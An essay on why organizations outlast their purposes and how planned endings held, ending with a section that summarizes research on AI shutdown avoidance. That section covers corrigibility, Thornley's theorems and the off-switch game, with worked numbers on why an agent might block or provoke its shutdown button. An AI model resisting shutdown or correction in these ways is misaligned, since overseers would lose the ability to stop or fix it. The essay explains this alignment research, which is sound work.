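Founders often tell an organization to close when it finishes a job, because they can't know how long the job will take. The organization may still persist, either because its leaders find it another job after it finishes the first or because nobody ever declares the first one finished.

### From polio to birth defects

President Franklin Roosevelt had caught polio, also known as infantile paralysis, in 1921. His National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis officially launched on January 3, 1938 (Waxman, 2018). The comedian Eddie Cantor asked radio listeners to mail dimes to the White House and named the appeal the March of Dimes, after the newsreel *The March of Time*, according to the March of Dimes' own history.

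The appeal grew very large. *Leads Dimes Drive*, a newspaper item from the 1954 campaign, describes volunteers in 3,100 counties and a target of $75 million. About a third of the money was for prevention, including the field test of a trial vaccine. By that year the foundation was collecting nearly half of all donations to American health charities, according to PBS's *polio crusade*, although tuberculosis, heart disease and cancer were greater threats to public health.

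On April 12, 1955, researchers announced that Jonas Salk's vaccine worked. US polio cases fell from about 29,000 that year to fewer than 6,000 in 1957. The foundation still paid for the care of people whom polio had already paralyzed, but it no longer needed volunteers in every county to raise money for developing a vaccine.

The sociologist David Sills studied the volunteers of the March of Dimes polio foundation in his 1957 book *The Volunteers*. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* describes the problem as what to do with volunteers' energy and devotion once their job is done. Sills expected goal succession, in which an organization that has achieved or lost its original purpose adopts a new one. The foundation's local chapters could serve another cause equally well, and many volunteers already saw the foundation as more than a campaign against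 one disease.

Sills also looked at older organizations that had faced the same problem. The Red Cross and the YMCA had moved on to new work and prospered. The Townsend movement, which campaigned for old-age pensions in the 1930s, lost most of its purpose once Social Security existed and dwindled into clubs that held social events and sold vitamins.

His prediction about the foundation soon came true. Eleanor Roosevelt, the president's widow, described its 20th anniversary celebration in her *My Day* column of January 8, 1958, and was delighted that the foundation saw its achievements "not as an ending, but as a beginning". That July, the foundation dropped "for Infantile Paralysis" from its name and announced that it would also work on birth defects, arthritis and viral diseases. Arthritis already had its own charity, and the foundation gradually concentrated on birth defects. In 1979 it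 officially took the name March of Dimes. The public had known that name for forty years, and it didn't mention polio, so the foundation could use it for the new cause.

### A bank that outlived German reparations

The Bank for International Settlements lost its main task before finishing it. Governments agreed to create the bank in January 1930, largely to handle the reparations Germany owed after the First World War, and it opened in Basel that May. Germany stopped paying in the summer of 1931 under a one-year moratorium, and a conference at Lausanne effectively canceled the debt in July 1932.

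The bank's statutes already gave it a second purpose, promoting cooperation among central banks, so its managers could do more of that instead of searching for a new purpose.

In July 1944, Allied delegates at the Bretton Woods conference recommended liquidating the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) "at the earliest possible moment". The bank had accepted gold from Germany's central bank during the war, some of it looted, and US officials thought the planned International Monetary Fund would make the BIS unnecessary. But the conference set no date and had no power to close the bank. Under the bank's statutes, liquidation required a three-quarters majority at its general meeting, where central banks held the votes, and many of them found the BIS useful. European central bankers defended it, and by 1948 the US government had dropped the idea. The bank then took on handling payments among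 the recovering European economies. It now has more than 60 member central banks and hosts the committee that sets international standards for bank capital.

### Whether a new goal is a failure

The case for letting an organization change its purpose is that a working organization is hard to build. A new charity for birth defects would have had to recruit volunteers in thousands of counties and persuade scientists and donors that it was competent. The polio foundation already had the volunteers, and it had just paid for one of the most successful medical projects in history. It also did useful work after the change, such as campaigning in the 1990s for adding folic acid to flour. The US government required this from 1998, which reduced the number of babies born with spina bifida.

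The objection is that almost any organization can make this argument when its job is done, and that the people who make it usually work there. Closing the foundation would have freed its donors' money for other causes, perhaps including diseases that killed more people than polio. Nobody knows whether donors would have given to those causes or kept the money.

When an organization takes on a new purpose, it matters a great deal whether the people who supply its money or powers can reconsider their support. The polio foundation announced its new causes, and donors who disliked them could stop giving the following January, though some no doubt kept giving out of habit. Taxpayers cannot withhold their share from an agency that changes its purpose, and people under investigation cannot opt out of its powers, so an agency needs new permission from lawmakers more than a charity needs it from donors.

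An agency also seems more likely to survive if it waits for lawmakers to act before changing its mission. In *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016) studied the same 142 US independent agencies as van Witteloostuijn and colleagues. Of these, 42 never changed their mission, while 13 changed it at least 20 times. Changing it had no clear effect on survival overall. But agencies that changed their mission a year before lawmakers changed the relevant law had more than seven times the usual risk of termination, while those that changed it two years after the law had about an eighth of the usual risk.

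These multiples are rough because mission changes just before a new law occurred in only about one of every hundred agency-years. An agency already in trouble may also be more likely to rewrite its mission and to attract lawmakers' attention. Still, the results suggest that the March of Dimes is a poor guide to how easily a public agency can save itself by finding a new cause.

### The Yugoslavia tribunal's deadlines

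In May 1993, the UN Security Council passed resolution 827, which created the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia for the "sole purpose" of prosecuting people responsible for serious crimes in the Yugoslav wars. The resolution set no closing date. The Council set three target dates ten years later, in resolution 1503, and a fourth in 2010, in resolution 1966.

| Target set | What the Council asked for | What happened |
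|---|---|---|
| August 2003 | Finish investigations by the end of 2004 | The prosecutor submitted the last war crimes indictments by about then |
| August 2003 | Finish all first trials by the end of 2008 | The last trial judgment came in November 2017 |
| August 2003 | Finish all work in 2010 | The tribunal closed in December 2017 |
| December 2010 | Finish the remaining work by the end of 2014 | The tribunal closed three years later |

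The tribunal met the only target that was mostly under its prosecutor's control. Trials could not start without defendants, and the tribunal had no police, so it depended on governments to arrest them. Serbia did not arrest Radovan Karadžić, the wartime political leader of the Bosnian Serbs, until July 2008. It arrested their military commander, Ratko Mladić, in May 2011 and the last fugitive, Goran Hadžić, that July, so the final trials could hardly have ended by 2008. Some defendants slowed their trials by acting as their own lawyers, and experienced staff left for more secure jobs as the closing date approached, which delayed the closing further.

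The judges also tried to shrink the task by sending cases against 13 defendants to courts in the region, which could by then hold war crimes trials.

A strict deadline could have encouraged fugitives to hide until the tribunal closed. The Council dealt with this in resolution 1966 by creating a successor court that could try anyone arrested too late for the tribunal to try. By July 2011, none of the 161 people the tribunal had indicted was still at large.

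An outsider can estimate how late such a project will be without judging any of these explanations. If the finishing date slips by *s* years for every year that passes, work with *L* years left will take *L*/(1 − *s*) years. The remaining time doubles if the date slips six months a year, and the work never finishes if the date slips a full year every year. Between August 2003 and December 2010, the tribunal's target moved from 2010 to 2014, a slip of about 0.55 years per year. At that rate, the work expected in 2010 to take four more years would have taken almost nine, but it took seven.

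### The body that remained

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia legally ceased to exist in December 2017, but its powers and unfinished cases went to a successor court, the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals. The Mechanism had already taken over from the UN tribunal for Rwanda, which closed in 2015. It heard the appeals of Karadžić and Mladić, raising Karadžić's sentence from 40 years to life and confirming Mladić's life sentence. The Yugoslavia tribunal's last chief prosecutor, Serge Brammertz, was also the Mechanism's prosecutor.

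When the Council created the Mechanism, it described the new body as "a small, temporary and efficient structure" that would shrink over time. The *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council, lists the Mechanism's duties as supervising sentences, protecting victims and witnesses, helping national prosecutors, keeping the archives, and handling other court business such as requests to review judgments.

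UN Press' *Briefing Security Council, International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals Head Highlights Court's* reports, from a Council debate in December 2025, that the Mechanism's staff had fallen by about 70 percent in six years and its budget by about half. Its trials are over. The judges formally ended the case of the last defendant, Félicien Kabuga, a businessman charged with genocide in Rwanda, after he died in May 2026. But Fulgence Kayishema, one of the last fugitives indicted over that genocide, was still in South Africa more than three years after his arrest there, although the Mechanism had ordered his transfer.

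The Mechanism's legal existence came into dispute in 2026. On July 3, Russia's foreign ministry announced that the Mechanism had ceased to exist two days earlier, when a two-year extension from 2024 ran out, and accused it of prolonging its life by "bureaucratic tricks" (RIA Novosti, Russian state news agency, *В МИД прокомментировали прекращение существования МОМУТ*, 2026). In August, nine Council members rejected the claim and maintained that the Mechanism continues under its statute and the Council's resolutions (Γαραντζιώτη, Cyprus News Agency, *Εννέα χώρες απορρίπτουν τον ρωσικό ισχυρισμό*, 2026).

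The nine have the better argument. Resolution 1966 gave the Mechanism four years and then further two-year periods "unless the Council decides otherwise". Brammertz's term as prosecutor ran out on June 30, not the Mechanism's mandate. The UN's catalog describes the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2740 (2024)* as appointing him until that date. The Mechanism has also kept working. The IRMCT (2026), as the Mechanism abbreviates itself, reports that its president presented its annual report to the UN General Assembly on October 21 and that its staff finished a two-day workshop for history teachers in Skopje ten days later.

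The two reversion points explain much of the conflict. If nobody acts, the Mechanism continues, so Russia needs a Council decision to close it, and any other permanent member can veto that. If the Mechanism needed renewal every two years, Russia could close it with its veto. But the prosecutor's appointment does expire unless the Council renews it. *Kraj Haga, sloboda za Mladića?* (Latif, 2026), an article in the Bosnian newspaper Dnevni avaz, reported that Russia, with China's support, was using negotiations over the appointment to demand a final closing date. Four weeks after the prosecutor's term ended, the Council had still not agreed.

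### Sentences, witnesses and archives

In June 2025, the Mechanism's president, Graciela Gatti Santana, told the Council that justice was not "a finite endeavour", according to UN Press' *President of International Residual Mechanism Tells Security Council*. A body whose purpose never ends can justify staying open forever. But some of the Mechanism's duties are hard to dispute. In December 2025 it was supervising the sentences of 40 prisoners and the protection of about 3,200 victims and witnesses, according to IRMCT's *President Gatti Santana briefs the UN Security Council*. The witnesses testified on the understanding that a court would keep their identities secret, and some of the people they testified against are still alive. Someone also has to decide whether a prisoner serving life can be released early. The Mechanism's president does that now, and Latif warns that other UN bodies could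 become more lenient if they took over.

Mladić was the most prominent example. In May 2026, when he was seriously ill, the Mechanism refused to let him go to Serbia for treatment. At the June debate, Russia called the refusal inhumane and demanded his release. Bosnia's representative answered that many mothers had died without finding even their children's bones to bury. Mladić died in custody in The Hague on August 27.

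These duties last for different lengths of time. A sentence ends when the prisoner is released or dies, so the number of prisoners will eventually reach zero. Witness protection also becomes less necessary as people die, though this may take decades. Helping national prosecutors has no such limit, since by Brammertz's count they are still looking for more than 2,000 suspects in the former Yugoslavia alone. The archives have to be kept as long as anyone wants to consult them. At the Council's June 2024 meeting, Russia complained that the Mechanism's leaders expected its remaining functions to last until 2052 (UN Security Council, 2024).

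A duty that must continue can pass to another organization. In December 2025, the UN Secretary-General proposed that the UN Secretariat take over the archives and the technical side of helping prosecutors, and Gatti Santana agreed. In June 2026, Gatti Santana presented a plan to transfer functions, cut staffing by nearly 90 percent and work from one location (*Address to the United Nations Security Council*, 2026). Brammertz was more cautious, arguing that the Mechanism should keep ultimate responsibility for the people serving its sentences (*Address of Mr. Serge Brammertz*, 2026).

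Russia goes further and wants national authorities and other UN bodies to take over everything, including the judicial work. This would be riskier, because some of those authorities have a stake in the cases. Serbia backed Mladić's release from the Mechanism's custody, though it guaranteed that he would keep serving his sentence under independent supervision. A court with a few judges and staff could keep the decisions about prisoners and witnesses while other offices took over the rest. UN News' *Security Council weighs future of UN war crimes mechanism as closure nears* (2026) reports that members at the June debate agreed that the Mechanism was never meant to be permanent but disagreed about how fast to close it.

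### Who reports how much work is left

The Council has relied heavily on the Mechanism's leaders to tell it how close they are to finishing. From 2004 the Yugoslavia tribunal's president and prosecutor had to assess its progress for the Council every six months, and the Mechanism's leaders have continued the practice. Gatti Santana's *Letter dated 18 May 2026 from the President* (2026) accompanies two such assessments, one by her and one by Brammertz. The leaders know the cases better than anyone else, and nothing suggests that they lie about them. But they choose what counts as remaining work, and they can describe each new request from a national prosecutor as a reason to continue.

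In February 2026 evaluators from the UN's internal oversight office found the Mechanism's mandate still relevant and adequately carried out. But they also found that the Mechanism had no clear completion strategy for the whole institution, which risked extending its operations "beyond what is justified". They recommended a plan with dates and costs for each way of transferring or completing its functions. Russia's foreign ministry accused the Mechanism of manipulating statistics, but RIA Novosti's report of the charge gives no evidence for it. The evaluators' criticism carries more weight, since they did not dispute the Mechanism's purpose.

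The polio foundation and the BIS had even more control over their own endings. The foundation's leaders decided that fighting polio no longer required the whole organization, and they also decided what it would do next. The bank's shareholders had to approve its liquidation. In both cases, closing depended on people who had reasons to keep the organization going.

### New York's temporary commission

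New York's legislature created the Temporary State Commission of Investigation in 1958, a few months after police found dozens of mob leaders meeting at a house in the village of Apalachin. The commission was to investigate organized crime, the conduct of public officials and, under its statute, any matter concerning "the public peace, public safety and public justice", a job so broad that it could never be finished.

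The commission lasted about half a century. The legislature kept extending it, with the word "temporary" still in its name, until it let the commission's authority expire in 2009. Because that authority had an expiry date, legislators could end the commission without deciding whether any corruption remained in New York, but only once they were willing to let the date pass.

### Renewing federal advisory committees

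The 1972 law that gives federal advisory committees a two-year limit also calls for the government to terminate a committee that no longer serves its purpose. The time limit is there in case agencies never do this.

The agency that a committee advises usually decides whether to renew it. The agency's head consults the General Services Administration, which oversees advisory committees, and then certifies that keeping the committee is in the public interest. The agency may value the committee's advice, or find it convenient to have outside experts who support its decisions. Either way, it has little reason to report that the committee has finished, particularly since closing one committee saves little money.

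Since 1980, presidents have signed about two dozen orders renewing groups of committees that they or their predecessors created. The President's Export Council, which advises on trade, dates from 1973 and was still being renewed fifty years later. Because each order covers a group, it is weak evidence that anyone has considered each committee. Renewal every two years may be reasonable for committees that advise on subjects that will always need attention, such as trade, but it makes less sense for a committee with one question to answer.

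Two presidents gave up on judging the committees one by one and set quotas instead. In 1993 Bill Clinton ordered agencies to close at least a third of the advisory committees that no statute required. Donald Trump gave a similar order in 2019 and capped most such committees at 350 government-wide. Joe Biden revoked Trump's order on his first day in office. A quota is crude, because an agency can meet it by closing inactive committees or merging two into one. But it made agency heads, who could always certify that a committee was useful, decide which third was the least useful.

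## Planned endings that held

The Yugoslavia tribunal closed seven years after the first deadline the Security Council set for it. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares, closed on the date Congress had set more than six years earlier.

### The Civil Aeronautics Board

Congress began comprehensive regulation of airline routes and fares in 1938, according to Navasarkian's *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector and the 1978 Airline Deregulation* (2022). The Board that came to run this system protected existing airlines. By 1978, six of the original sixteen major airlines had disappeared and the Board had not let in a single new one, a former general counsel of the Transportation Department wrote for FindLaw. The Board was also small, with an annual budget of $22 million, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*.

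Senate hearings in 1975 drew attention to flights within California and Texas, which the Board did not regulate and which cost much less than interstate flights of similar length. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter made Alfred Kahn, an economist who favored competition, the Board's chairman, and Kahn began loosening the rules before Congress changed the law. Carter's prepared text, in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Remarks for Signing of Airline Deregulation Legislation* (2023), credits the Board under Kahn with the first real competition among domestic airlines. Most large airlines and the airline unions opposed deregulation at first, although United, the largest, supported it. The Senate passed its bill 83 to 9, and the House passed its own 363 to 8.

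The U.S. *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* removed the Civil Aeronautics Board's powers in stages. From the start, the Board could not reject a fare as too low unless the fare was below half of a standard level or the Board judged it predatory. From July 1979, an airline could also charge up to 5 percent above the standard level, unless it dominated the route. The Board's power to decide who could fly a domestic route ended on December 31, 1981, and its power over domestic fares ended on January 1, 1983. The provision that created the Board expired on January 1, 1985.

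The act also assigned many of the Board's remaining duties to other agencies. The Transportation Department would take over international aviation and subsidies for flights to small towns, the Justice Department would review mergers, and the Postal Service would negotiate its own domestic mail rates. The Board had to give Congress an opinion on whether the Board should continue, but only a new law could keep it open.

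The act left out some of the Board's duties. GAO's *The Civil Aeronautics Board Should Expand Its Sunset Planning* (1980) found that the Board had set up six task forces, five to transfer functions and one to abolish the rest, but that they were mostly working out which employees would move. Nobody was deciding what should happen to the omitted duties, most of which protected consumers. For example, the Board made airlines describe in their fare filings how they would compensate passengers bumped from overbooked flights. That requirement would end with the filings in January 1983 unless the Board first rewrote it as a regulation. The Federal Trade Commission was the obvious agency to take over much of this work, but the law barred it from regulating airlines.

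Congress took more than four years to fill the gaps. In 1981 the Board and the Transportation Department each proposed a bill that would have assigned the leftover duties and closed the Board ahead of schedule, but neither passed. In 1982 Congress postponed the transfer of domestic merger reviews by two years. When President Ronald Reagan signed that law, he repeated his commitment to closing the Board by January 1, 1985 (Reagan Library, 1982).

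GAO's *The Future of the Civil Aeronautics Board's Consumer Protection Functions* (1984) reported that officials from airlines, trade associations, state agencies and consumer groups generally agreed that a new law was needed. That June, GAO's *Legislation Needed To Clarify Future Of Consumer Protection And Federal Preemption* (1984) warned that without one, some consumer rules would lapse and others might stay on the books with no agency able to enforce them. The Board had received more than 8,000 consumer complaints in 1983.

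Reagan signed the *Civil Aeronautics Board Sunset Act of 1984* on October 4, 1984, less than three months before the deadline. The act gave the Transportation Department the Board's remaining powers under the main aviation law, except those Congress had assigned elsewhere. Employees, records, contracts and unspent money moved with the duties they served, and the receiving agency could use the money only for its original purpose. Under the act's savings clause, existing orders stayed valid only if they belonged to a duty that was moving to another agency. The clause therefore could not keep the old route and fare controls going, whereas the savings clause behind Section 702 did keep surveillance going.

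Authority to review airline mergers went to the Transportation Department instead of the Justice Department and was set to end on January 1, 1989. In 1986 the Transportation Department approved two large mergers, Northwest with Republic and TWA with Ozark, over the Justice Department's objections. Its review authority expired on schedule.

The Board ceased to exist legally, and both its authority over domestic routes and fares and the work of setting them ended. Much of its other work continued. The job of collecting airline statistics, for example, went to one office of the Transportation Department and then, in May 1995, to another (U.S. Department of Transportation, 1995). Even a temporary rule written for the transition lasted longer than the Board. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates safety, had issued the rule in 1978, partly because the Board was due to close. FAA's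 *Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 38 Certification and Operating Requirements* (1985) extended it a few days after the Board closed.

### The Resolution Trust Corporation

Congress created the Resolution Trust Corporation in August 1989 to deal with the failure of hundreds of savings and loan institutions, or thrifts. The corporation took over failed thrifts, protected their insured depositors and sold their assets. GAO's *Financial Audit* (1996) reports that it closed 747 thrifts with assets of $402 billion in book value and protected 25 million deposit accounts. GAO estimated the cost at $87.9 billion.

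The corporation was originally due to close at the end of 1996. In 1993 Congress moved the date up by a year, and the corporation closed on time. But Congress also twice postponed the deadline for taking in new thrifts, from August 1992 to June 1995. Together, these changes cut the time between the last new case and the closure from more than four years to six months.

As a result, the Resolution Trust Corporation closed before the cleanup was complete, as GAO had warned in *Cleanup of the Thrift Industry* (1995). Its remaining assets, about $8 billion or 2 percent of the original total, went to a fund run by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and had managed the Resolution Trust Corporation until early 1992. In testimony six months before the closure, the FDIC (1995) described many of these assets as hard to sell, for example because the land was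 contaminated. It also expected to inherit about 300 failed thrifts whose affairs were still open, 700 active contracts and many unresolved legal cases.

The two organizations had planned for this through a joint task force, which started work in February 1994, almost two years before the closure, and divided the transfer into 28 areas. They also tried to make sure the corporation had set aside enough money to cover losses on the assets it transferred, so that the FDIC would not have to ask Congress for more each year.

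Even earlier, managers had expected the wave of failures to pass, so they hired mostly temporary employees. By 1995 about three-quarters of the corporation's workforce had time-limited appointments, and about 900 people held temporary promotions. The workforce fell from a peak of 8,500 in early 1992 to about 5,200 in April 1995. About 1,300 of those who remained had long-term rights to a job at the FDIC, which was cutting its own staff.

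One deadline did interfere with the corporation's work. In December 1991 Congress gave it $25 billion to cover losses but let it commit the money only until April 1, 1992. Congress didn't lift that limit until December 1993, so for about twenty months the corporation could not use the remaining money to close more thrifts.

Hardly anyone campaigned to keep the corporation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Resolution Trust Corporation*, critics accused it at different times of dumping thrifts' assets on the market and of selling them too slowly.

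### The independent counsel law

After the Watergate scandal, Congress wanted senior officials to face prosecutors whom the president could not easily fire. A 1978 law let a panel of three judges appoint such a prosecutor, later called an independent counsel, at the attorney general's request. The law was set to expire after five years.

Congress renewed the law in 1983 and 1987. It let the law lapse in December 1992, when many Republicans resented Lawrence Walsh's long investigation of the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran. Congress revived the law in June 1994. By the next deadline, on June 30, 1999, many Democrats resented Kenneth Starr's investigation, which had led to President Bill Clinton's impeachment. Both Starr and Attorney General Janet Reno opposed another renewal. A few senators from both parties proposed a revised version, but Congress did not pass it.

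The judges could no longer appoint new counsels, but existing ones could finish their investigations. David Barrett had been investigating since 1995 whether Henry Cisneros, Clinton's first housing secretary, had lied to the FBI about payments to a former mistress. Cisneros pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor in 1999. Barrett's final report came out in January 2006, more than six years after the law expired, and his investigation cost over $20 million.

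For new cases, the Justice Department wrote regulations that let the attorney general appoint a special counsel and dismiss one for good cause. Robert Mueller investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election under those regulations. Investigations of senior officials continued, but with less independence from the administration than under the old law.

### Atlantic Philanthropies

Charles Feeney, who made his fortune in duty-free shops, secretly gave most of it in the 1980s to the foundation that became Atlantic Philanthropies. Atlantic began without a deadline like the one Julius Rosenwald had imposed on his trustees. In 2002 its board decided to spend everything, as Feeney wanted, and to close by about 2020.

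The foundation made its last grant commitments in 2016 and used the next four years to pay them out and close its offices. It dissolved in September 2020, when Feeney was 89, after giving away about $8 billion. Its staff left in stages as their work ran out.

Atlantic arranged for part of its work to continue by committing more than $600 million to fellowship programs that universities and other partners would run after it closed. But some organizations, particularly in Ireland, lost one of their largest private donors. They had years of warning but no vote on Atlantic's board and no way to make it reserve money for them.

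### The inspector general for Afghanistan

In 2008 Congress created a special inspector general to audit American spending on the reconstruction of Afghanistan. The office was to end 180 days after the unspent reconstruction money fell below $250 million. This condition was easy to check, but it made the office's lifespan depend on how fast other agencies spent money.

American troops left in August 2021 and the government they had supported collapsed, but the United States kept sending aid, and the unspent balance stayed above the threshold. In 2022 the State Department and the US Agency for International Development stopped cooperating with many of the auditors' requests, arguing that the aid was now humanitarian and fell outside the office's remit.

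In December 2024 Congress replaced the condition with a date, January 31, 2026. The office had hired many of its employees under a federal law for temporary organizations, so they had no permanent posts to lose. The inspectors general of the ordinary departments were to handle any remaining oversight. In its last major report, published in December 2025, the office found that waste, fraud and abuse had consumed at least $26 billion of roughly $148 billion in reconstruction money. By then the Trump administration had ended nearly all aid to Afghanistan, so there was little left to audit.

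### The five endings compared

| | Who decided | Powers removed in steps? | Who took over | What happened to staff | Who wanted it to survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Aeronautics Board | Congress, in 1978 | Yes, from 1978 to 1985 | Mainly the Transportation Department | Some moved with continuing duties | Few people by 1984, though many wanted its consumer rules kept |
| Resolution Trust Corporation | Congress, in 1989 and 1993 | Partly, as new cases stopped six months before | FDIC | Most had temporary jobs, and some moved to the FDIC | Hardly anyone |
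| Independent counsel law | Congress, by not renewing it in 1999 | No | Special counsels under the attorney general | Existing counsels finished their cases | A few senators from both parties |
| Atlantic Philanthropies | Its board, in 2002 | Yes, as grants stopped four years before | Partners running its fellowships | Left in stages | Some of the groups it funded |
| Afghanistan inspector general | Congress, in 2008 and 2024 | No | Ordinary inspectors general | Many had temporary jobs | Nobody with much influence |

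### How much the date mattered

The failed bills of 1981 suggest that the Civil Aeronautics Board's end date helped close it, even though both parties wanted it closed. The Board and the Transportation Department both wanted an earlier closure, and the president supported deregulation, but Congress passed neither bill. Under a permanent law, the same inaction would have kept the Board open, but because the Board had an end date, the worst that inaction could do was leave its consumer rules in confusion.

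The expiration date probably mattered in a similar way for the independent counsel law. Few legislators would want to vote to abolish a law against official misconduct while their own party's officials were under investigation. In 1999 they could let the law expire instead.

But an end date did much less where an activity had determined defenders. The 1978 airline act guaranteed small towns subsidized flights for ten years, through a program called Essential Air Service. The towns wanted to keep their flights, and many members of Congress represented such towns. Congress extended the program in 1987, before the ten years were up, and made it permanent in 1996. The same act had also set an end date for the Board, and that date held. Much like the wool payments, the subsidy went to particular recipients who would notice its loss, whereas the Board's old protection of airlines had become worth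 less to them each year.

The independent counsel law also shows how much depends on politics. The sunset clause worked the same way at each deadline, but Congress renewed the law twice, let it lapse for eighteen months, and finally gave it up. Its decisions changed with the number of legislators who had seen a counsel investigate their own side.

Removing the Civil Aeronautics Board's powers in steps may have helped sustain political support for closing it. By the end of 1984, airlines had been choosing their own domestic routes for three years, and new airlines such as People Express had built their business on low fares. A bill to restore the Board's powers would have faced opposition from companies that didn't exist in 1978. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because support for ending the Board was already overwhelming when it lost its first powers.

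The temporary appointments at the Resolution Trust Corporation may also have reduced resistance to closing it, since most of the staff had never been promised a career there. But many of them would still have liked another year. It probably mattered more that the agency was running out of failed thrifts and Congress could hand the rest to an experienced agency.

Atlantic's method depended least on anyone's continued good behavior. Until 2016, its board could still have decided to keep any money it had not yet committed. Once the money was gone, neither the board nor the grantees could restart the foundation without another fortune. Congress, by contrast, can always revive an agency, just as it revived the independent counsel law in 1994.

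### Five cases chosen because they ended

These five cases can't show how often planned endings hold, because each was chosen for having ended or having a firm end date. They also can't show which features made the endings hold, because planned endings that failed or came late had many of the same features. For example, the Yugoslavia tribunal had target dates, a shrinking caseload and a named successor, and DOGE's temporary organization had a fixed end date and some staff on loan.

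A proper test would start with every organization created with an end date. Researchers would record how each ending was supposed to work and who stood to lose from it, then check which organizations closed on time and what happened to their work. None of the large studies of agency survival did this.

Five cases are also too few to separate causes that tend to occur together. Legislators are more willing to write a firm date, name a successor and hire temporary staff when they already expect little opposition. None of the five organizations had powerful supporters fighting for it at the end, so the cases provide almost no evidence about whether careful design can overcome their resistance. Supporters won in the closest thing to a test, the small-town air subsidy.

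## Why an AI agent might avoid shutdown, and attempts to prevent it

Organizations outlast their end dates mostly because people want them to. An AI agent can have human defenders too, as GPT-4o did. But some researchers think a capable agent might avoid shutdown without its users' help, because it can't finish its task once it has stopped. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". By this argument, the agent needs only a goal and the ability to plan, not feelings such as a fear of death.

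### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, imagined an agent with a shutdown button and looked for a goal that would make it behave well around that button. They wanted the agent to meet five conditions:

- It shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It doesn't try to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
- It doesn't press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
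- Any agent it builds also obeys shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, reduces these to three requirements: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Each is easy to achieve alone. The game-playing program MuZero, for example, is easy to shut down because it doesn't know that people can stop it and couldn't prevent them if it did. The difficulty arises with agents that understand their situation well enough to do useful work in the wider world.

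Suppose a company gives an agent only one goal, to sign up as many customers as possible by the end of the year. If someone shuts it down in June, it will sign up nobody for the rest of the year. An agent that plans ahead will therefore treat a shutdown as a loss, even though the company never told it to protect itself. Soares and colleagues point out that this remains true even if the agent realizes that its programmers meant to give it a different goal. The agent judges a correction by its current goal, so it counts the correction as a mistake if it would lead to fewer sign-ups.

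### Thornley's theorems in numbers

Suppose an agent assigns a value of 10 to continuing to run. It assigns 4 to being shut down, which is above zero because it has already done part of its task. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, there is a 50 percent chance that someone will press it, so the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If the agent can reduce that chance to 20 percent, the expected value rises to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8.

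The gain of 1.8 is the 30-percentage-point reduction in the chance of a stop multiplied by the difference of 6 in how the agent values the two outcomes. Even a small difference gives the agent some reason to interfere if interfering has no downside. If it valued a stop at 12 instead of 4, it would gain by making a stop more likely.

Thornley's first theorem reaches the same conclusion without requiring the agent to put numbers on outcomes. In his setting, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the chance of a press. He makes six assumptions about the agent:

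- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options it has.
- It predicts what would follow from each action and uses those predictions to choose.
- It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to interfere with the button.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, shifting probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
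- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it likes better.

An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers to keep running, or to get the button pressed if it prefers to stop.

Developers who want a shutdownable agent therefore have to make at least one of the assumptions false. Most are hard to give up. For example, an agent that couldn't think one step ahead would be of little use. The obvious candidate is the assumption that the agent doesn't care about interfering. Developers could train it to dislike interfering, but Thornley sees two ways this could fail. The agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference that came up in training, or its aversion might be too weak when it has an unusually large amount to gain.

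The first theorem applies only if the agent has a preference about the button, and Thornley's second theorem suggests that a useful agent usually will. Suppose an agent prefers discovering more facts to fewer, and could find from zero to five in either a short run or a long one. That makes 36 pairs of one short run and one long run. If the agent always either prefers one of two outcomes or values them equally, it can be indifferent about at most 6 of those pairs, so it has a preference in at least 30.

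According to a third theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to influence its shutdown. An agent patient enough to prefer 101 facts later to 50 facts now will also give up 50 facts now to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from getting the 101. This is a problem for developers, who want patient agents because long projects require them.

### Rewarding the agent for stopping

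Soares and colleagues considered rewarding the agent for shutting down when the button is pressed. In the example above, a developer could use this reward to raise the value of shutting down from 4 to 10. The expected value would then be 10 however likely the button was to be pressed, so the agent would gain nothing by changing that likelihood.

But the reward has to be exactly right. The agent gains by preventing a button press if the reward is too small, and by provoking one if it is too large. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent unable to press its own button might deliberately cause harm to make its programmers press it. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, compares the right balance to a knife edge. If a new opportunity raises the value of continuing to run from 10 to 11, the agent again has a reason to avoid shutdown.

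Stuart Armstrong, one of Soares's coauthors, proposed a correction that keeps adjusting the reward so that the two values stay equal. Thornley considers this promising but notes that Soares and colleagues found several ways such agents still fail. One inherent weakness is that an agent indifferent to its shutdown button has no reason to repair the button when it breaks.

### The off-switch game

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, suggested making the agent uncertain about what people want, so that it would treat a person's decision to switch it off as evidence that its plan was bad. They analyzed the idea as a simple game between a person and a robot.

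Suppose the robot is considering an action worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If it acts at once, the expected value is 6 − 4 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. It could also propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. If the person always decides correctly, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is higher than either alternative.

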